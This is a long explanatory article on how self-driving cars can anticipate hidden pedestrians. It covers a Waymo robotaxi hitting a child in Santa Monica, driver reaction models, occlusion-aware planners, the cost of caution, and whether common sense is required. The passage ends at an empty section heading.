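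A child running out from behind an SUV is about as sudden as road hazards get, which would explain why the modelled driver seems to have reacted so fast. Waymo's comparison was generous to humans in this respect. With a textbook reaction time of one second, the company could have claimed that a human would have hit the girl without slowing down at all.

NIEON is demanding in other ways too. Engineers simulate braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and count only the best result, although a real driver would have to choose one. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that nobody drives with such constant attention, that the model is simplified, and that applying it sometimes takes expert judgement.

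The main test of the model is by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a study that Waymo first released in 2022. The researchers reconstructed fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. In simulation, they then put either NIEON or Waymo's ADS in the place of the driver who had to respond to somebody else's mistake. There were 16 cases in which the simulated ADS entered a conflict:

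| | NIEON | Waymo's ADS |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 10 of 16 (62.5%) | 12 of 16 (75%) |
| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 84% | 93% |

NIEON also made five of the remaining six collisions less severe. In every case, the ADS reduced the risk of serious injury more than NIEON did. This is reasonable evidence that Waymo's software responds well to emergencies, although the sample is small and all the researchers worked for Waymo.

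The study shows what would happen if drivers responded as NIEON does, but not that they do, so it is much weaker evidence about how a real person would have responded in Santa Monica. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) warns that the estimated chance that a skilled, attentive driver could have prevented a collision "strongly depends" on which driver model the researchers choose. It suggests checking such models against real people in driving simulators.

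### Drivers who plan ahead

In NIEON, one model supplies the response time and another supplies the evasive manoeuvre. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), from Delft University of Technology and Waymo, tried to get both from a single process in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. They drew on *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience that living things act to minimise surprise over time. Surprise here includes failing to get what they want, such as a trip without a collision.

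The simulated driver repeats the same steps many times:

1. Estimate where the other vehicle is and how fast it is moving, from the size of its image on the eye and how quickly that image grows. Growth below a certain rate goes unnoticed.
2. Imagine many possible paths for the other vehicle.
3. Check how well the current plan would turn out on those paths, and add any shortfall to a running total of surprise.
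4. If the total is still below a threshold, carry on and extend the plan by one step. If it reaches the threshold, drop the plan and choose a new one.

The driver picks the plan with the lowest *expected free energy*. This score is lower when a plan better serves the driver's goals, such as keeping up speed, staying in lane and avoiding collisions, and when it would provide more useful information. The researchers also gave the driver human limitations, such as needing 0.2 seconds to move a foot between pedals.

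They compared the model with data on how human drivers responded to three situations, none involving a pedestrian: a car in front braking suddenly, an oncoming car cutting across the driver's path, and a car pulling out of a side road without giving way. They adjusted the model's settings by hand to fit the first two and left them unchanged for the third. The model closely reproduced when people responded, whether they braked or swerved, and how they did so.

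The model rates a plan more highly if it provides information, so a simulated driver could slow down beside a parked van to get a better view around it before anyone appeared. Schumann and colleagues cite earlier work that used active inference to model how drivers deal with blocked views. In their own tests, however, they expected information to have little effect because the driver could do hardly anything to reduce the uncertainty.

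The other feature works against early caution, because the simulated driver mostly predicts that other vehicles will obey the rules and gives rule-breaking much weight only after detecting some. Without this bias, it would keep making needless evasive manoeuvres in case a car in the next lane swerved across. Letting an ADS assume that other people will behave reasonably is much the same compromise. But the simulated driver becomes more cautious only about a vehicle it can already see, and responding to a ball would require caution about an empty gap where a child might appear.

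### Whether the clock starts too late

In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, says models like NIEON are useful but measure only what happens once the child is visible. They do not consider whether the car should have been driving more cautiously beforehand. He argues that at drop-off time it is ordinary for a child to come out from among stopped vehicles, and that a careful driver would slow down because of the setting. He adds that the word "suddenly" in Waymo's statement excuses very little, because a pedestrian can hardly appear from behind an SUV any other way.

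Koopman makes the same argument about a crash six days earlier, in which a robotaxi from another company, Zoox, hit the opening door of a parked car. Zoox called the contact unavoidable. He replies that a careful driver might have slowed down or moved over if someone had just parked or was still sitting in the car. Critics of self-driving cars had used this kind of hazard as an example years before.

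The idea of surprise could account for some of this. A driver's expectations determine when response timing begins, so an analyst could start timing when a ball bounces out, since the ball is surprising. In Santa Monica, there may have been no such moment. The queue had been in view all along, and a driver who approached it slowly and warily would have been acting out of habit rather than responding to anything new. An analyst can't credit the driver for that habit using a model that only times responses.

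The choice of starting speed has the same effect. Waymo compared its car with a human "in this same situation", which presumably means one already driving at 17 mph. With the half-second delay worked out above, a driver starting at about 13.5 mph would have hit the girl at 6 mph, and one starting at just under 13 mph would have stopped in time. So Waymo's claim that its car did better than an attentive human holds only if that human would have passed the queue at more than about 13 or 14 mph. No one seems to have published measurements of how fast people drive there at 8:30 on a school day.

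Waymo has a good reply to part of this. Scanlon and colleagues distinguish between avoiding a conflict and avoiding a collision once in one. They tested only the second, and NIEON was never meant to cover both. Leaving out early caution can also make an ADS look worse. Waymo says that in an earlier simulation of the Chandler crashes, the ADS prevented more than half of the potentially avoidable fatal collisions without any urgent manoeuvre. In one example, it slowed down early to let a vehicle ahead turn left. The comparison with NIEON then covered only cases in which the ADS had entered a conflict, so it left out the conflicts the ADS had avoided.

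This shows that the software can avoid trouble early, whereas Koopman describes a car that drives at the limit until a collision is imminent. However, the vehicle turning left was in plain view, unlike the girl in Santa Monica, who was hidden. Waymo does not say how many of the crashes its software prevented involved a hidden person.

Real drivers may also be less careful than the careful driver Koopman describes. The researcher William Riggs, quoted in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, pointed out that Waymo's cars follow the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster car would have done more harm. Research on hazard perception gives this some support, since even experienced drivers often miss precursors to hazards in their surroundings. But an ADS that drives better than the average person could still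 have been going too fast here, and slowing down by another 1 or 2 mph would barely have delayed it.

The robotaxi may have been well below the 25 mph limit because it was being cautious, or equally because it was still speeding up. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle in the queue, so if each vehicle took up about 7 metres, the crash was roughly 30 metres from the junction. A car pulling away gently from a stop could easily reach 17 mph in that distance.

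Axios' *Robot vs. human* reports that Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA who now runs a robotics centre at George Mason University, called on Waymo to release its video. She wanted to know what the child was doing before emerging. The NTSB has established that the girl got out on the far side of the vehicle, but has not said whether the robotaxi's cameras could see the door open or her head moving past the windows. If they could, the ADS had a much more specific warning than a queue of cars.

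NHTSA has asked Waymo for video of the 30 seconds before contact, along with a version that shows the car's planned path and the paths it predicted for people nearby. It also asked how the cars detect children and groups of children. These records should help show whether the car was about to speed up and whether it was allowing for anybody behind the queue. The public copy of Waymo's reply omits the answers.

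## Allowing for people the car cannot see

A self-driving car can slow down beside a parked van even if its software contains nothing about balls or children. The software tracks which parts of the road and pavement are in view, so it can also work out which parts are hidden. The planner can then allow for an imaginary person or vehicle there, called a *phantom road user*, and choose a speed from which the car could stop if a real one came into the road.

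### How fast a car can pass a parked van

Suppose a car passes a parked van with 2 metres between them, and a child runs straight across the road from half a metre beyond the van's far end. The car's sensor is in the middle of its roof, about 3 metres from the side of the van. When the sensor is still 10 metres short of the van's far corner, the van hides the child until the child is within about 15 centimetres of being level with its side.

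At 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), the child then takes 0.67 seconds to cross the 2-metre gap and reach the car's path. At just under 15 mph, the car would travel about 4.4 metres in that time without braking. It also needs about 4.4 metres to stop, assuming, as for the earlier stopping distances, that it starts to brake after 0.2 seconds and slows at 7 m/s². The car can therefore stop in time if the child appears further ahead than that. If the child appears closer, the front of the car will get past first as long as the car doesn't brake, although the child may run into its side.

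At 25 mph the two distances no longer match. The car travels 7.5 metres in 0.67 seconds but needs 11.2 metres to stop. If the child appears between 7.5 and 11.2 metres ahead, the car can neither stop in time nor get past first. Setting the two distances equal gives the highest speed at which this cannot happen:

highest speed = 2 × deceleration × (gap / child's speed − delay)

| Gap between car and van | Highest speed if the child runs at 3 m/s | Highest speed if the child walks at 1.5 m/s |
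|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 4 mph | 15 mph |
| 1.5 m | 9 mph | 25 mph |
| 2 m | 15 mph | 35 mph |
| 3 m | 25 mph | 56 mph |

A car that passes 2 metres from the van instead of 1 metre can go more than three times as fast with the same protection against a running child. In *AVs and the Drive for Pedestrian Safety*, Mobileye, an Israeli company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology, mentions giving parked vehicles more room for this reason.

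The speed assumed for the hidden child matters just as much. With a 1-metre gap, the limit is 15 mph for a walking child and 4 mph for a running one. With a gap of 3 metres or less, a human driver who takes a second to brake could not meet this standard for a running child at any speed. People pass parked vans much closer than that every day, so they evidently accept some risk.

### Planning for the worst case

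The calculation above covers one child on one path. Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, describe a general method that covers every path a hidden vehicle could take. The planner repeats these steps ten times a second:

1. Compare the sensors' field of view with a map, and find each edge of the view from which a hidden vehicle could reach the car's path.
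2. Place one phantom at each of these edges. It has ranges instead of exact values: it may be anywhere along the edge, moving at anything from zero to 10% above the speed limit, and heading up to 22.5 degrees to either side.
3. Work out everywhere that the phantom could get to over the next few seconds, given the limits of acceleration and the layout of the lanes. This area is its *reachable set*, and it grows with time.
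4. Take the next tenth of a second of the car's intended drive and add a braking manoeuvre to the end of it.
5. If the combined path stays clear of every reachable set, carry on. Otherwise, try a slower version. If no version passes, carry out the braking manoeuvre that passed the check a tenth of a second ago.

The car therefore always has a way to stop that the software has already checked. The method allows for a hidden vehicle at every relevant edge, so nobody has to estimate how likely one is.

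Orzechowski and colleagues tested this method in simulation, with perfect sensors. In one test, a car approached a T-junction at 9 m/s (20 mph) while a large container hid a vehicle coming along the main road. Without phantoms, the car did not slow down until the other vehicle appeared, and then even full braking could not have prevented a collision unless the other driver reacted. With phantoms, the car slowed down early and stopped to give way. If the main road had been empty, it would have slowed to about 2.4 m/s (5 mph) before it could see far enough to pull out.

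A car that plans for gentle stops has to drive more slowly all the time. Orzechowski and colleagues chose a braking rate of 4 m/s², which is gentler than an emergency stop. At that rate, a car travelling at 9 m/s takes 2.25 seconds to stop. A child running at 3 m/s could cover nearly 7 metres in that time, enough to cross most of a residential street. In the example of the van with a 2-metre gap, braking at 4 m/s² instead of 7 would lower the car's limit from 15 to 8 mph.

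However, this version of the method would not have protected the child, because it places phantoms only in traffic lanes. It also ignores lanes whose traffic has to give way. Other researchers later extended the approach to hidden pedestrians and cyclists and tried it on a real car.

*Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) keeps the sets manageable by including only behaviour that formalised traffic rules allow. CommonRoad's software tool *SPOT* also assumes that other road users obey the rules, but when one breaks a rule, it stops assuming that this road user will follow that rule and enlarges their reachable set. This is a sensible safeguard for people the sensors have detected, but a hidden child cannot trigger it before coming into view.

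Planners can also rule out some possible hidden road users by remembering what was visible earlier. *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking* describes how a car can narrow down where hidden road users might be as it moves and its view changes. This lets it drive more efficiently while keeping its safety guarantee. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) includes a hidden vehicle only if it could have stayed out of sight in all the recent views. This works well when the hidden road user is a moving car, which cannot stay behind a small obstacle for long. It should help much less with a child, who can stand behind a van for as long as the van is there.

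### What a car may assume about a hidden pedestrian

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and two colleagues at Mobileye, sets out rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which aim to ensure that a car is never responsible for a crash. RSS also begins with the worst case, but it limits how bad that case can be.

The limited-visibility rule requires the car to assume that any hidden position may contain a road user moving at any possible speed, unless the resulting situation would be "unreasonable". What counts as unreasonable depends on the maximum speeds that engineers or regulators choose for hidden road users, which may vary with location, right of way and other conditions. Once a hidden road user comes into view, at what the paper calls the *exposure time*, the car must respond as it would to any other.

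Under the paper's rule, a self-driving car may assume that a pedestrian behind a parked car will not run out in front of it. The self-driving car could obey this rule, hit a child who ran out, and not be responsible under RSS.

The distance its rules allow for a visible pedestrian depends heavily on the pedestrian's assumed speed. The rules assume that a person standing in a residential street could accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second and then slow down at the same rate, moving half a metre in total. A car could therefore pass safely 2 metres away. By the same formula, somebody already running at 10 km/h (6 mph) would need about 5 metres to stop, which would take them into the car's path. Both figures assume that the pedestrian notices the danger and tries to stop, which a child chasing a ball may not do.

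Mobileye also described the rule in a way that sounds stricter in *RSS Explained* (2019). It wrote that it is unreasonable to expect pedestrians to jump out on a main thoroughfare, but reasonable near a school or in a residential neighbourhood, so drivers there must be cautious when they pass parked cars. On this reading, a car outside a school at drop-off time, as in Santa Monica, should allow for a child stepping out. The mathematics is compatible with either reading, because the car's caution depends on the values somebody enters.

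Researchers at Intel Labs tried to base these values on data. In *Handling residual risk in traffic situations with occluded road users* (2022), Gassmann, Dey and colleagues used recorded motorway traffic to estimate how slowly a hidden vehicle ahead might be travelling. A planner could assume a speed of at least 87 km/h to cover 99.73% of cases, but would have to lower that to 68 km/h to cover 99.99% and to 20 km/h to cover 99.9999%. Each reduction makes the self-driving car much more cautious. Similar estimates for children would need recordings of how often they run out from behind parked vehicles, and how fast.

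### Weighing the chance that someone is there

In both of the previous approaches, a hidden person is either possible enough to plan for or too unreasonable to consider. A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) uses probabilities instead. It is a mathematical description of how to make a series of decisions without knowing everything about the situation. *PORCA* (2018), a system for driving among crowds of pedestrians, uses one to control a vehicle's speed along a path that another program has chosen. For the parked van, the parts of a POMDP would be:

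- **States:** the possible situations, such as "no child behind the van" or "a child about to run out", along with the car's position and speed.
- **Actions:** speed up, keep going or brake.
- **Transition probabilities:** how likely each action is to lead to each new situation.
- **Observations:** what the sensors may detect in each situation, and how likely they are to detect it.
- **Rewards:** points for making progress, with a small penalty for harsh braking and a huge one for hitting somebody.

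The planner cannot observe the full state, so it keeps a *belief*, a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every observation. If the car edges forward and more of the space behind the van turns out to be empty, the planner lowers the probability that a child is there. It searches a tree of possible future actions and observations and picks the action with the best average result. It can therefore make the car slow down or move over just to see more, because better information leads to better decisions later.

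*Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (2019) combined a POMDP with automatic emergency braking and tested it on pedestrian scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme. With some reward settings, the car drove so cautiously that it never needed emergency braking. With others, it passed the obstacles faster and needed emergency braking every time to avoid a collision. The researchers found it hard to choose suitable settings. A test that counts only collisions could rate both versions equally, even though only one slowed down in advance.

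A planner also has to estimate how likely it is that a hidden person is present. Some planners base this estimate partly on the map, and assign a higher probability to a hidden pedestrian near a crossing. Others learn it from recorded traffic. *Scene Informer* (2023) uses the road layout and the movement of visible road users to estimate where hidden ones are and where they may go. When its developers altered the recorded movement of the visible traffic, the estimates of hidden traffic changed to match. *Don't double it* (2026) builds on this work by removing duplicate predictions and distinguishing between hidden cars, pedestrians and cyclists. Such a system could in principle learn that a ball makes a hidden child more likely, but only if it received the ball as an input and had enough examples.

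### Recent tests

*OnCue* (2026) tests reaction and anticipation separately, using simulated scenarios in which a road user emerges from a hidden area. One of the planners, PDM-Closed, generates several possible paths, scores them and follows the best. It collided in 29.8% of the reactive tests and 75.8% of the anticipatory ones. The researchers then changed the scoring so that certain sideways contacts also counted as the planner's fault. Collisions fell to 18.4% in the reactive tests but only to 73.0% in the anticipatory ones, where the planner needed to slow down before the danger was visible.

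*OnCue* also measures how much caution slows a car. The researchers had a simple planner brake at up to 5 m/s² for phantom hazards near parked vehicles. For comparison, they slowed an ordinary planner, which ignored hidden areas, to match the typical distance the cautious planner covered in four seconds when nobody emerged. This required cutting the ordinary planner's target speed to 30% of its normal value, for example from 25 mph to 7.5 mph.

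This comparison is a good idea because any planner will hit fewer people if it drives slowly everywhere. A planner that allows for hidden people should do better than an equally slow one that ignores them. If it doesn't, the geometry has no benefit that a lower speed limit wouldn't also provide.

*Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a planner meant to lose less time by planning two paths at once, one that makes good progress and a more cautious fallback. Both begin with the same short stretch, so the car can start driving before it has to choose between them. In a simulated junction with a blocked view, a planner that ignored the hidden area collided with other vehicles and the two-path planner did not, though a single junction is not enough to give a collision rate. Each calculation took about 24 milliseconds on average, fast enough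 to repeat around 40 times a second, which suggests that computing time is no longer much of an obstacle.

Researchers have also begun to penalise needless caution. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests driving models by asking for their planned path at several moments before a hidden pedestrian emerges. It checks whether the model has begun to slow down and whether its path would hit the pedestrian. For two of the models, it also capped the rate of unnecessary braking before the pedestrian emerged at 10%. Without such a cap, a model could pass by braking beside every obstacle.

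### The cost of slowing down everywhere

On a narrow street with cars parked along both sides, a self-driving car may have only a metre to spare on each side. To guarantee that it would not hit a running child, it would have to drive at about 4 mph, a brisk walking pace. A 500-metre street would then take about four and a half minutes, instead of 45 seconds at 25 mph. With 2 metres to spare, the car could drive at up to about 15 mph, which would add about half a minute compared with 25 mph. Many people might accept that delay outside a school, but probably not on every street in a city.

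Mobileye uses the same kind of street to argue that the safest car is not always the best one. It says a car prepared for a child on a fast electric bike would have to drive "very, very slowly" and would block traffic, and that no human drives like that. It wants regulators to define what risk is reasonable. Mobileye has a commercial interest in cars that keep up with traffic, but it is right that somebody has to set the balance between safety and traffic flow. If regulators don't, developers will when they choose the speed of a phantom or the size of a penalty.

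Adams expected developers to make their cars too cautious. He thought companies would fear the public relations disaster that would follow the first time a driverless car killed a child, so they would programme their cars to give way to everybody. Even if anticipating the child is as easy as he believed, someone still has to decide how much delay is justified by a small chance that a child will appear.

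Human drivers make this decision separately on each street, and they don't all decide the same way. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, point out that automated vehicles need a systematic policy that applies across the whole fleet. One of their examples is a crossing with limited visibility, where slowing down protects pedestrians but holds up traffic. They interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, who consistently put safety first but also cared about efficiency, comfort and public acceptance. The study helps to identify what a policy should consider, but it does not establish how much delay is justified to reduce the risk to a child.

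Another way to reduce this drawback is to shrink the hidden area. The Autopian's *A Self Driving Waymo Hit a Kid* suggests that, with a shared communications network, cars that had already passed the girl in Santa Monica could have warned the robotaxi about her. This use of radio is better than the one in the 2012 white paper because the child does not need a transmitter. But the network does not exist yet, and it would help only when another suitably equipped vehicle could detect the child.

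### What the ball adds

A ball gives the car a reason to slow down at one particular gap for a few seconds. The strength of that reason depends on how often children run out, how often a ball comes first, and how often balls come out with nobody behind them. Nobody seems to have published these figures, so the ones below are assumptions.

Suppose cars pass gaps between parked vehicles 10 billion times at 25 mph. In 100 of those passes, a child runs out too close for the car to stop, although it could have stopped from 15 mph. A ball comes out before the child in 20 of those 100 cases. In total, balls come out 20,000 times, nearly always with no child close behind.

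Before the ball appears, the chance of such a child is 1 in 100 million. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance afterwards:

chance of a child given a ball = chance of a child × chance of a ball if a child is coming / overall chance of a ball

= (1 in 100 million) × (1 in 5) / (1 in 500,000) = 1 in 1,000

A child running into the road is still unlikely, but 100,000 times more likely than before the ball appeared. A driver would be right to slow down for every ball, even though it would nearly always turn out to be unnecessary.

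To see why, compare the delays. Slowing gently from 25 to 15 mph, holding that speed for 10 metres and then speeding up again costs about 1.5 seconds. A car that stays at 15 mph along a whole row of parked vehicles loses less time per gap, about 0.36 seconds if there is a gap every 6 metres. Assume that slowing down prevents every one of these collisions:

| Policy | Total delay over 10 billion gaps | Collisions prevented | Delay per collision prevented |
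|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 15 mph past every gap | 113 years | 100 | About 14 months |
| Slow to 15 mph only for a ball | 8 hours | 20 | 25 minutes |

People could reasonably disagree about the first policy, though many would gladly accept 14 months of delay, spread over millions of journeys, to keep one child from being hit. Hardly anyone would object to the 25 minutes under the second policy. That delay would stay small even if the assumptions were far off. If ten times as many balls came out with no child behind them, it would be about four hours per collision prevented.

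However, slowing down only for balls would prevent a fifth of the collisions in this example. Of the 80 collisions without a ball, some would have other precursors, such as an open car door or other children on the pavement, and some would have none. Even a car that recognised every precursor would still need some general caution on streets where children are likely, and quick brakes for when that caution is not enough.

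The car can also use the time since the ball appeared to judge when it can speed up again. If four out of five children who follow a ball do so within three seconds, then after three seconds with no child the chance that one will appear has fallen from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 5,000. A POMDP planner would make this change automatically when it updated its belief. It could also raise the probability again after a second ball or a child's shout, provided that the system could detect these cues and had an estimate of how much each one changes the probability.

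RSS could account for a ball more simply, because its limits for hidden road users may depend on conditions in the scene. A developer could set those limits so that, for a few seconds after a ball rolls out of a gap, the car no longer assumes that nobody will run out.

To use the ball in either way, the software needs a link between balls and children. An engineer can write that link by hand and estimate the probabilities, as in the example above, but would have to do the same for every other object that might have a child behind it, or find a system that can work out the connections itself.

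## Does anticipating the child require common sense?

AI researchers use "common sense" to mean general knowledge of objects, people and their purposes, and the ability to apply it to new cases. *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (Gunning, 2018), written at DARPA, the US defence research agency, divides this knowledge into three parts, and the ball example involves all three. *Intuitive physics* covers how objects behave, including the fact that a ball does not start rolling by itself. *Intuitive psychology* covers what people want and do. For example, a child wants the ball back and may not look for traffic. The third part consists of facts that any adult knows, such as that balls are toys.

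Such things are so obvious that people rarely state them, which makes them hard to collect for a machine. Gunning argues that without them, a machine cannot behave reasonably in an *unforeseen situation*, a kind of situation its developers had not listed. Melanie Mitchell applies the same idea to cars in her essay on The Next Web. She traces common sense back to infancy. At two to five months, babies know that an object still exists when something blocks their view of it, and by 15 months they have a basic grasp of what another person can see.

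A rule that a child may follow a ball into the road gives a car one piece of common-sense knowledge, but the car has common sense only if it can also handle situations for which it was given no rule.

### The argument in five steps

Critics of self-driving cars seldom set out the whole argument, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. A driver who slows down for a ball infers an unseen person from a precursor.
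2. There are too many possible precursors for anyone to list.
3. Handling a precursor that nobody listed takes general knowledge.
4. Systems trained on recorded driving lack that knowledge.
5. These systems will therefore fail on some precursors.

Drivers may not always make the inference in step 1. The example is so familiar that a driver might brake without thinking of a child, much as people stop at a red light without thinking about the cross traffic. Crundall similarly suggests that experienced drivers match a scene against hazards stored in memory.

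This makes the ball a weak test of common sense. An engineer can deal with it by writing one rule, or by putting enough examples into the training data. Less famous precursors are more revealing, and so are harmless objects that resemble a hazard:

| What the driver sees | What may follow | What would change the inference |
|---|---|---|
| A ball bounces out from between parked cars | A child chases it | Somebody has already picked it up |
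| An empty pushchair stands at the kerb beside a parked car | A toddler who has climbed out wanders into the road | It stands next to the bins with a "free" notice on it |
| A woman on the pavement holds a dog lead with no dog on it and looks across the road | The dog runs out, or she steps out to fetch it | The dog is sitting at her feet |
| A snowman stands on the verge | Nothing, so the car should not brake | A large snowball rolls into the road beside it |

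An empty dog lead is a difficult case because part of the warning is the dog's absence, which a perception system cannot detect as an object. The knowledge graph that Wickramarachchi and colleagues proposed might help the car infer that a dog is nearby. The car would still need to account for the possibility that a loose dog will run into traffic and that its owner will follow without looking.

The snowman example tests for the opposite mistake, braking when there is no need. Mitchell's snowman stands in the road, and a driver would steer around it but might drive through an ordinary heap of snow. In Mind Matters, Brendan Dixon moves the snowman to the roadside and imagines a learner who fails a driving test by braking for it. A car that braked for everything unusual would handle the ball, the pushchair and the lead, but it would also brake needlessly for the roadside snowman.

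Such examples don't stay useful for long, because once a critic publishes one, a developer can add a rule for it or film a few hundred versions to train on. Mitchell expected a similar problem with DARPA's research programme, which planned to test programs with experiments designed for babies. She thought developers might train a program to pass those tests without giving it the general abilities that lead a baby to pass them.

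### Are there too many precursors to list?

*AUTO-DISCERN* (Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2021), which describes a rule-based driving system, says that people use fairly few common-sense rules while driving and reports that 35 had been catalogued. Such a small number seems optimistic for precursors of hazards, because an object's meaning depends on what it is doing and where. If there are 200 kinds of object, each doing one of five things in one of ten kinds of place, there are 10,000 combinations. Cases like the woman with the lead, which involve at least two objects, add more.

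However, developers don't have to list every object. Nearly all precursors call for the same response, which is to slow down or move over, and many are objects that something else has set moving. According to Gunning, young children expect an object to move only if something else touches it. An engineer could turn this into a broad rule that when an object comes out of a hidden gap, whatever set it moving may follow. That would cover balls, frisbees, runaway scooters, rolling pushchairs and toys that don't exist yet.

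The wind also moves things, so the car would sometimes slow down for a carrier bag. The rule would miss the stationary pushchair and the dog lead. Broad rules can shorten the list a great deal, but it will probably always be incomplete.

### Substitutes for general knowledge

A car that passes parked vehicles slowly enough to stop for a hidden child does not need to recognise a pushchair. Another substitute for common sense is to slow down for anything unfamiliar. Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, tried a version of this in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. They put animals in the road ahead of a car whose vision network had not been trained on animals. The network identified none of them, but its estimate of its own uncertainty tended to rise when an animal was ahead. When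 the uncertainty passed a threshold, a second program checked for an obstacle. The combined system found 29% of the animals in one simulated town and 33% in another, with no false alarms.

Finding a third of the animals is much better than finding none, but a driver who noticed only one in three would be dangerous. Kimbrell and colleagues attribute the misses to the uncertainty estimate, which did not always trigger the second program when it should have. Lowering the threshold might catch more animals, but would probably also make the car slow down for more harmless but unusual objects, such as snowmen.

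Neither substitute for common sense helps much with the woman holding the lead. She is in plain view on an open pavement, and pedestrians are the most familiar thing in the training data. Whether she steps into the road depends on what she wants, so a system has to consider her intentions, or at least the usual signs of them.

A car can therefore avoid hitting a child without general knowledge by driving slowly past every gap, although slowing down only for precursors delays it far less. A developer whose software recognises few precursors can make up for much of that by making its cars drive more slowly, if passengers and other road users will tolerate it.

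### What training on driving data leaves out

Dixon's version of step 4 is that self-driving cars "can and will do only what their training data taught them". Mitchell is more careful, and bases her doubts about training data on how today's networks learn. They pick up statistical patterns passively, whereas babies start with some innate knowledge and add to it by exploring and interacting with other people.

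Her doubt is reasonable for a network trained only on recorded drives. An empty pushchair rarely appears in such recordings, and a toddler running out from behind one hardly ever does, so the network has very few examples from which to learn the connection. It might still learn something broader. By 2018, as Gunning describes, researchers were training networks to predict what would happen next in ordinary video, without anyone labelling the events. One group trained a network on films of small towers of blocks, and it learned to predict accurately which towers would fall without being given a rule about balance.

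Success with blocks shows that a network can learn some intuitive physics from examples, but the method may not extend to motives. A child's wish to get a ball back is harder to see in a video than a leaning tower. Developers can also now start with a network trained on text and images from the web, which contain much more about children and pushchairs than any collection of recorded drives. Step 4 is therefore no longer true by definition, and researchers have to test whether it holds for each system.

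The conclusion in step 5 is almost certainly correct, but it doesn't show that self-driving cars are more dangerous than human drivers, since even experienced drivers miss some precursors. To show that, a critic would need to know how often each kind of driver fails and what happens next. A car that misses the ball, for example, may still brake in time for the child. The argument from common sense is a good reason to look for such failures, but it doesn't show how many there will be.

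### Does the car need to understand anything?

Dixon, who denies that AI can reason, would not be satisfied even by a car that slowed down at all the right moments. But the child's safety depends on the car's speed when she runs out, so two cars that always choose the same speeds are equally safe, whether or not they can reason.

Engineers still have a practical reason to ask what a system has learned, because they can test only a small share of the situations it will meet and need to know whether it will also behave well in the rest. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist whom Mitchell quotes, warns that the public may assume a program that passes a test has the intelligence of a person who passes it. A person who slows down for a ball will probably also slow down for a rolling pushchair, but an engineer can be much less sure that a car will, because it may have learned only about balls.

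One way to find out is to vary the scene. The car should slow down if a frisbee comes out of the gap instead of a ball, but not if the ball is bouncing behind a school's tall fence or a child is carrying it away from the road. A system that handled many such variations correctly, including ones its developers had never seen, would have all the understanding that this part of the job requires, even if philosophers disagreed about whether to call it understanding.

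### Writing common sense in logic

Some researchers have tried to supply the missing knowledge by writing it as logical rules. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, suggested in the 1950s that programs could get common sense this way. Those working on driving mostly use *answer set programming*, in which people write facts and rules and software works out which conclusions fit them.

Its main attraction is that it can handle *default rules*, which hold unless there is evidence of an exception. Kothawade and colleagues give the example of a moving car: normally there is a driver inside, but anybody who learns that the car is a robotaxi withdraws that conclusion. A child following a ball is also a default. The rule below is an illustration in simplified code, not taken from any of these systems:

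```
expect_child(Gap, T) :-
    came_out_of(Object, Gap, T0), ball(Object),
    T >= T0, T - T0 < 5,
    not picked_up(Object, T).

slow_down(T) :-
    expect_child(Gap, T), approaching(Gap, T).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". Under the first rule, the car should expect a child at a gap if a ball came out of it less than five seconds ago and there is no evidence that anybody has picked the ball up. Under the second, the car should slow down if it is approaching a gap where it expects a child. Unlike a network that receives only two seconds of video, a program with the first rule would still take account of the ball after it had rolled out of sight, provided it stored the time the ball came out.

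AUTO-DISCERN, the system that Kothawade and colleagues built at the University of Texas at Dallas, makes all its driving decisions with rules of this type. It takes a list of facts about one moment, such as the car's speed and lane, the traffic lights and the objects nearby, and a short-term goal from the navigation system. For each possible action, some rules give reasons to take it and others forbid it. For example, the car should consider moving to the left lane if there is an obstacle ahead, unless that lane is occupied. The system can also print the chain of rules behind a decision, which would be valuable after a crash.

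Kothawade and colleagues give no rule for a child following a ball. Their examples treat an object in the lane as something to brake for or steer around, so a ball that had already crossed the lane would prompt neither response. Adding the missing rule would take only a few minutes, which is a strength of the approach, but its weakness is that somebody first has to notice the rule is missing.

Kothawade and colleagues tested the system on frames from KITTI, a public collection of recorded drives, with objects labelled by hand. The main published results are computing times, which averaged between 0.1 and 0.4 seconds per frame depending on the surroundings. They also report that the system chose correctly in every case they tried where a machine-learning system had failed, but they do not give the number of cases. Kimbrell and colleagues, who share a co-author with that team, call these evaluations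 "ad hoc" and point out that none of them used a simulator.

The design is also slow. It takes one snapshot per second, then allows half a second to analyse the picture and another half to choose an action. If a child appeared just after a snapshot, nearly two seconds could pass before the car decided to brake, and at 25 mph it would travel about 22 metres in that time. That delay might be acceptable for slowing down early, but the car would need a separate system for emergency braking.

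### Reasoning about hidden objects

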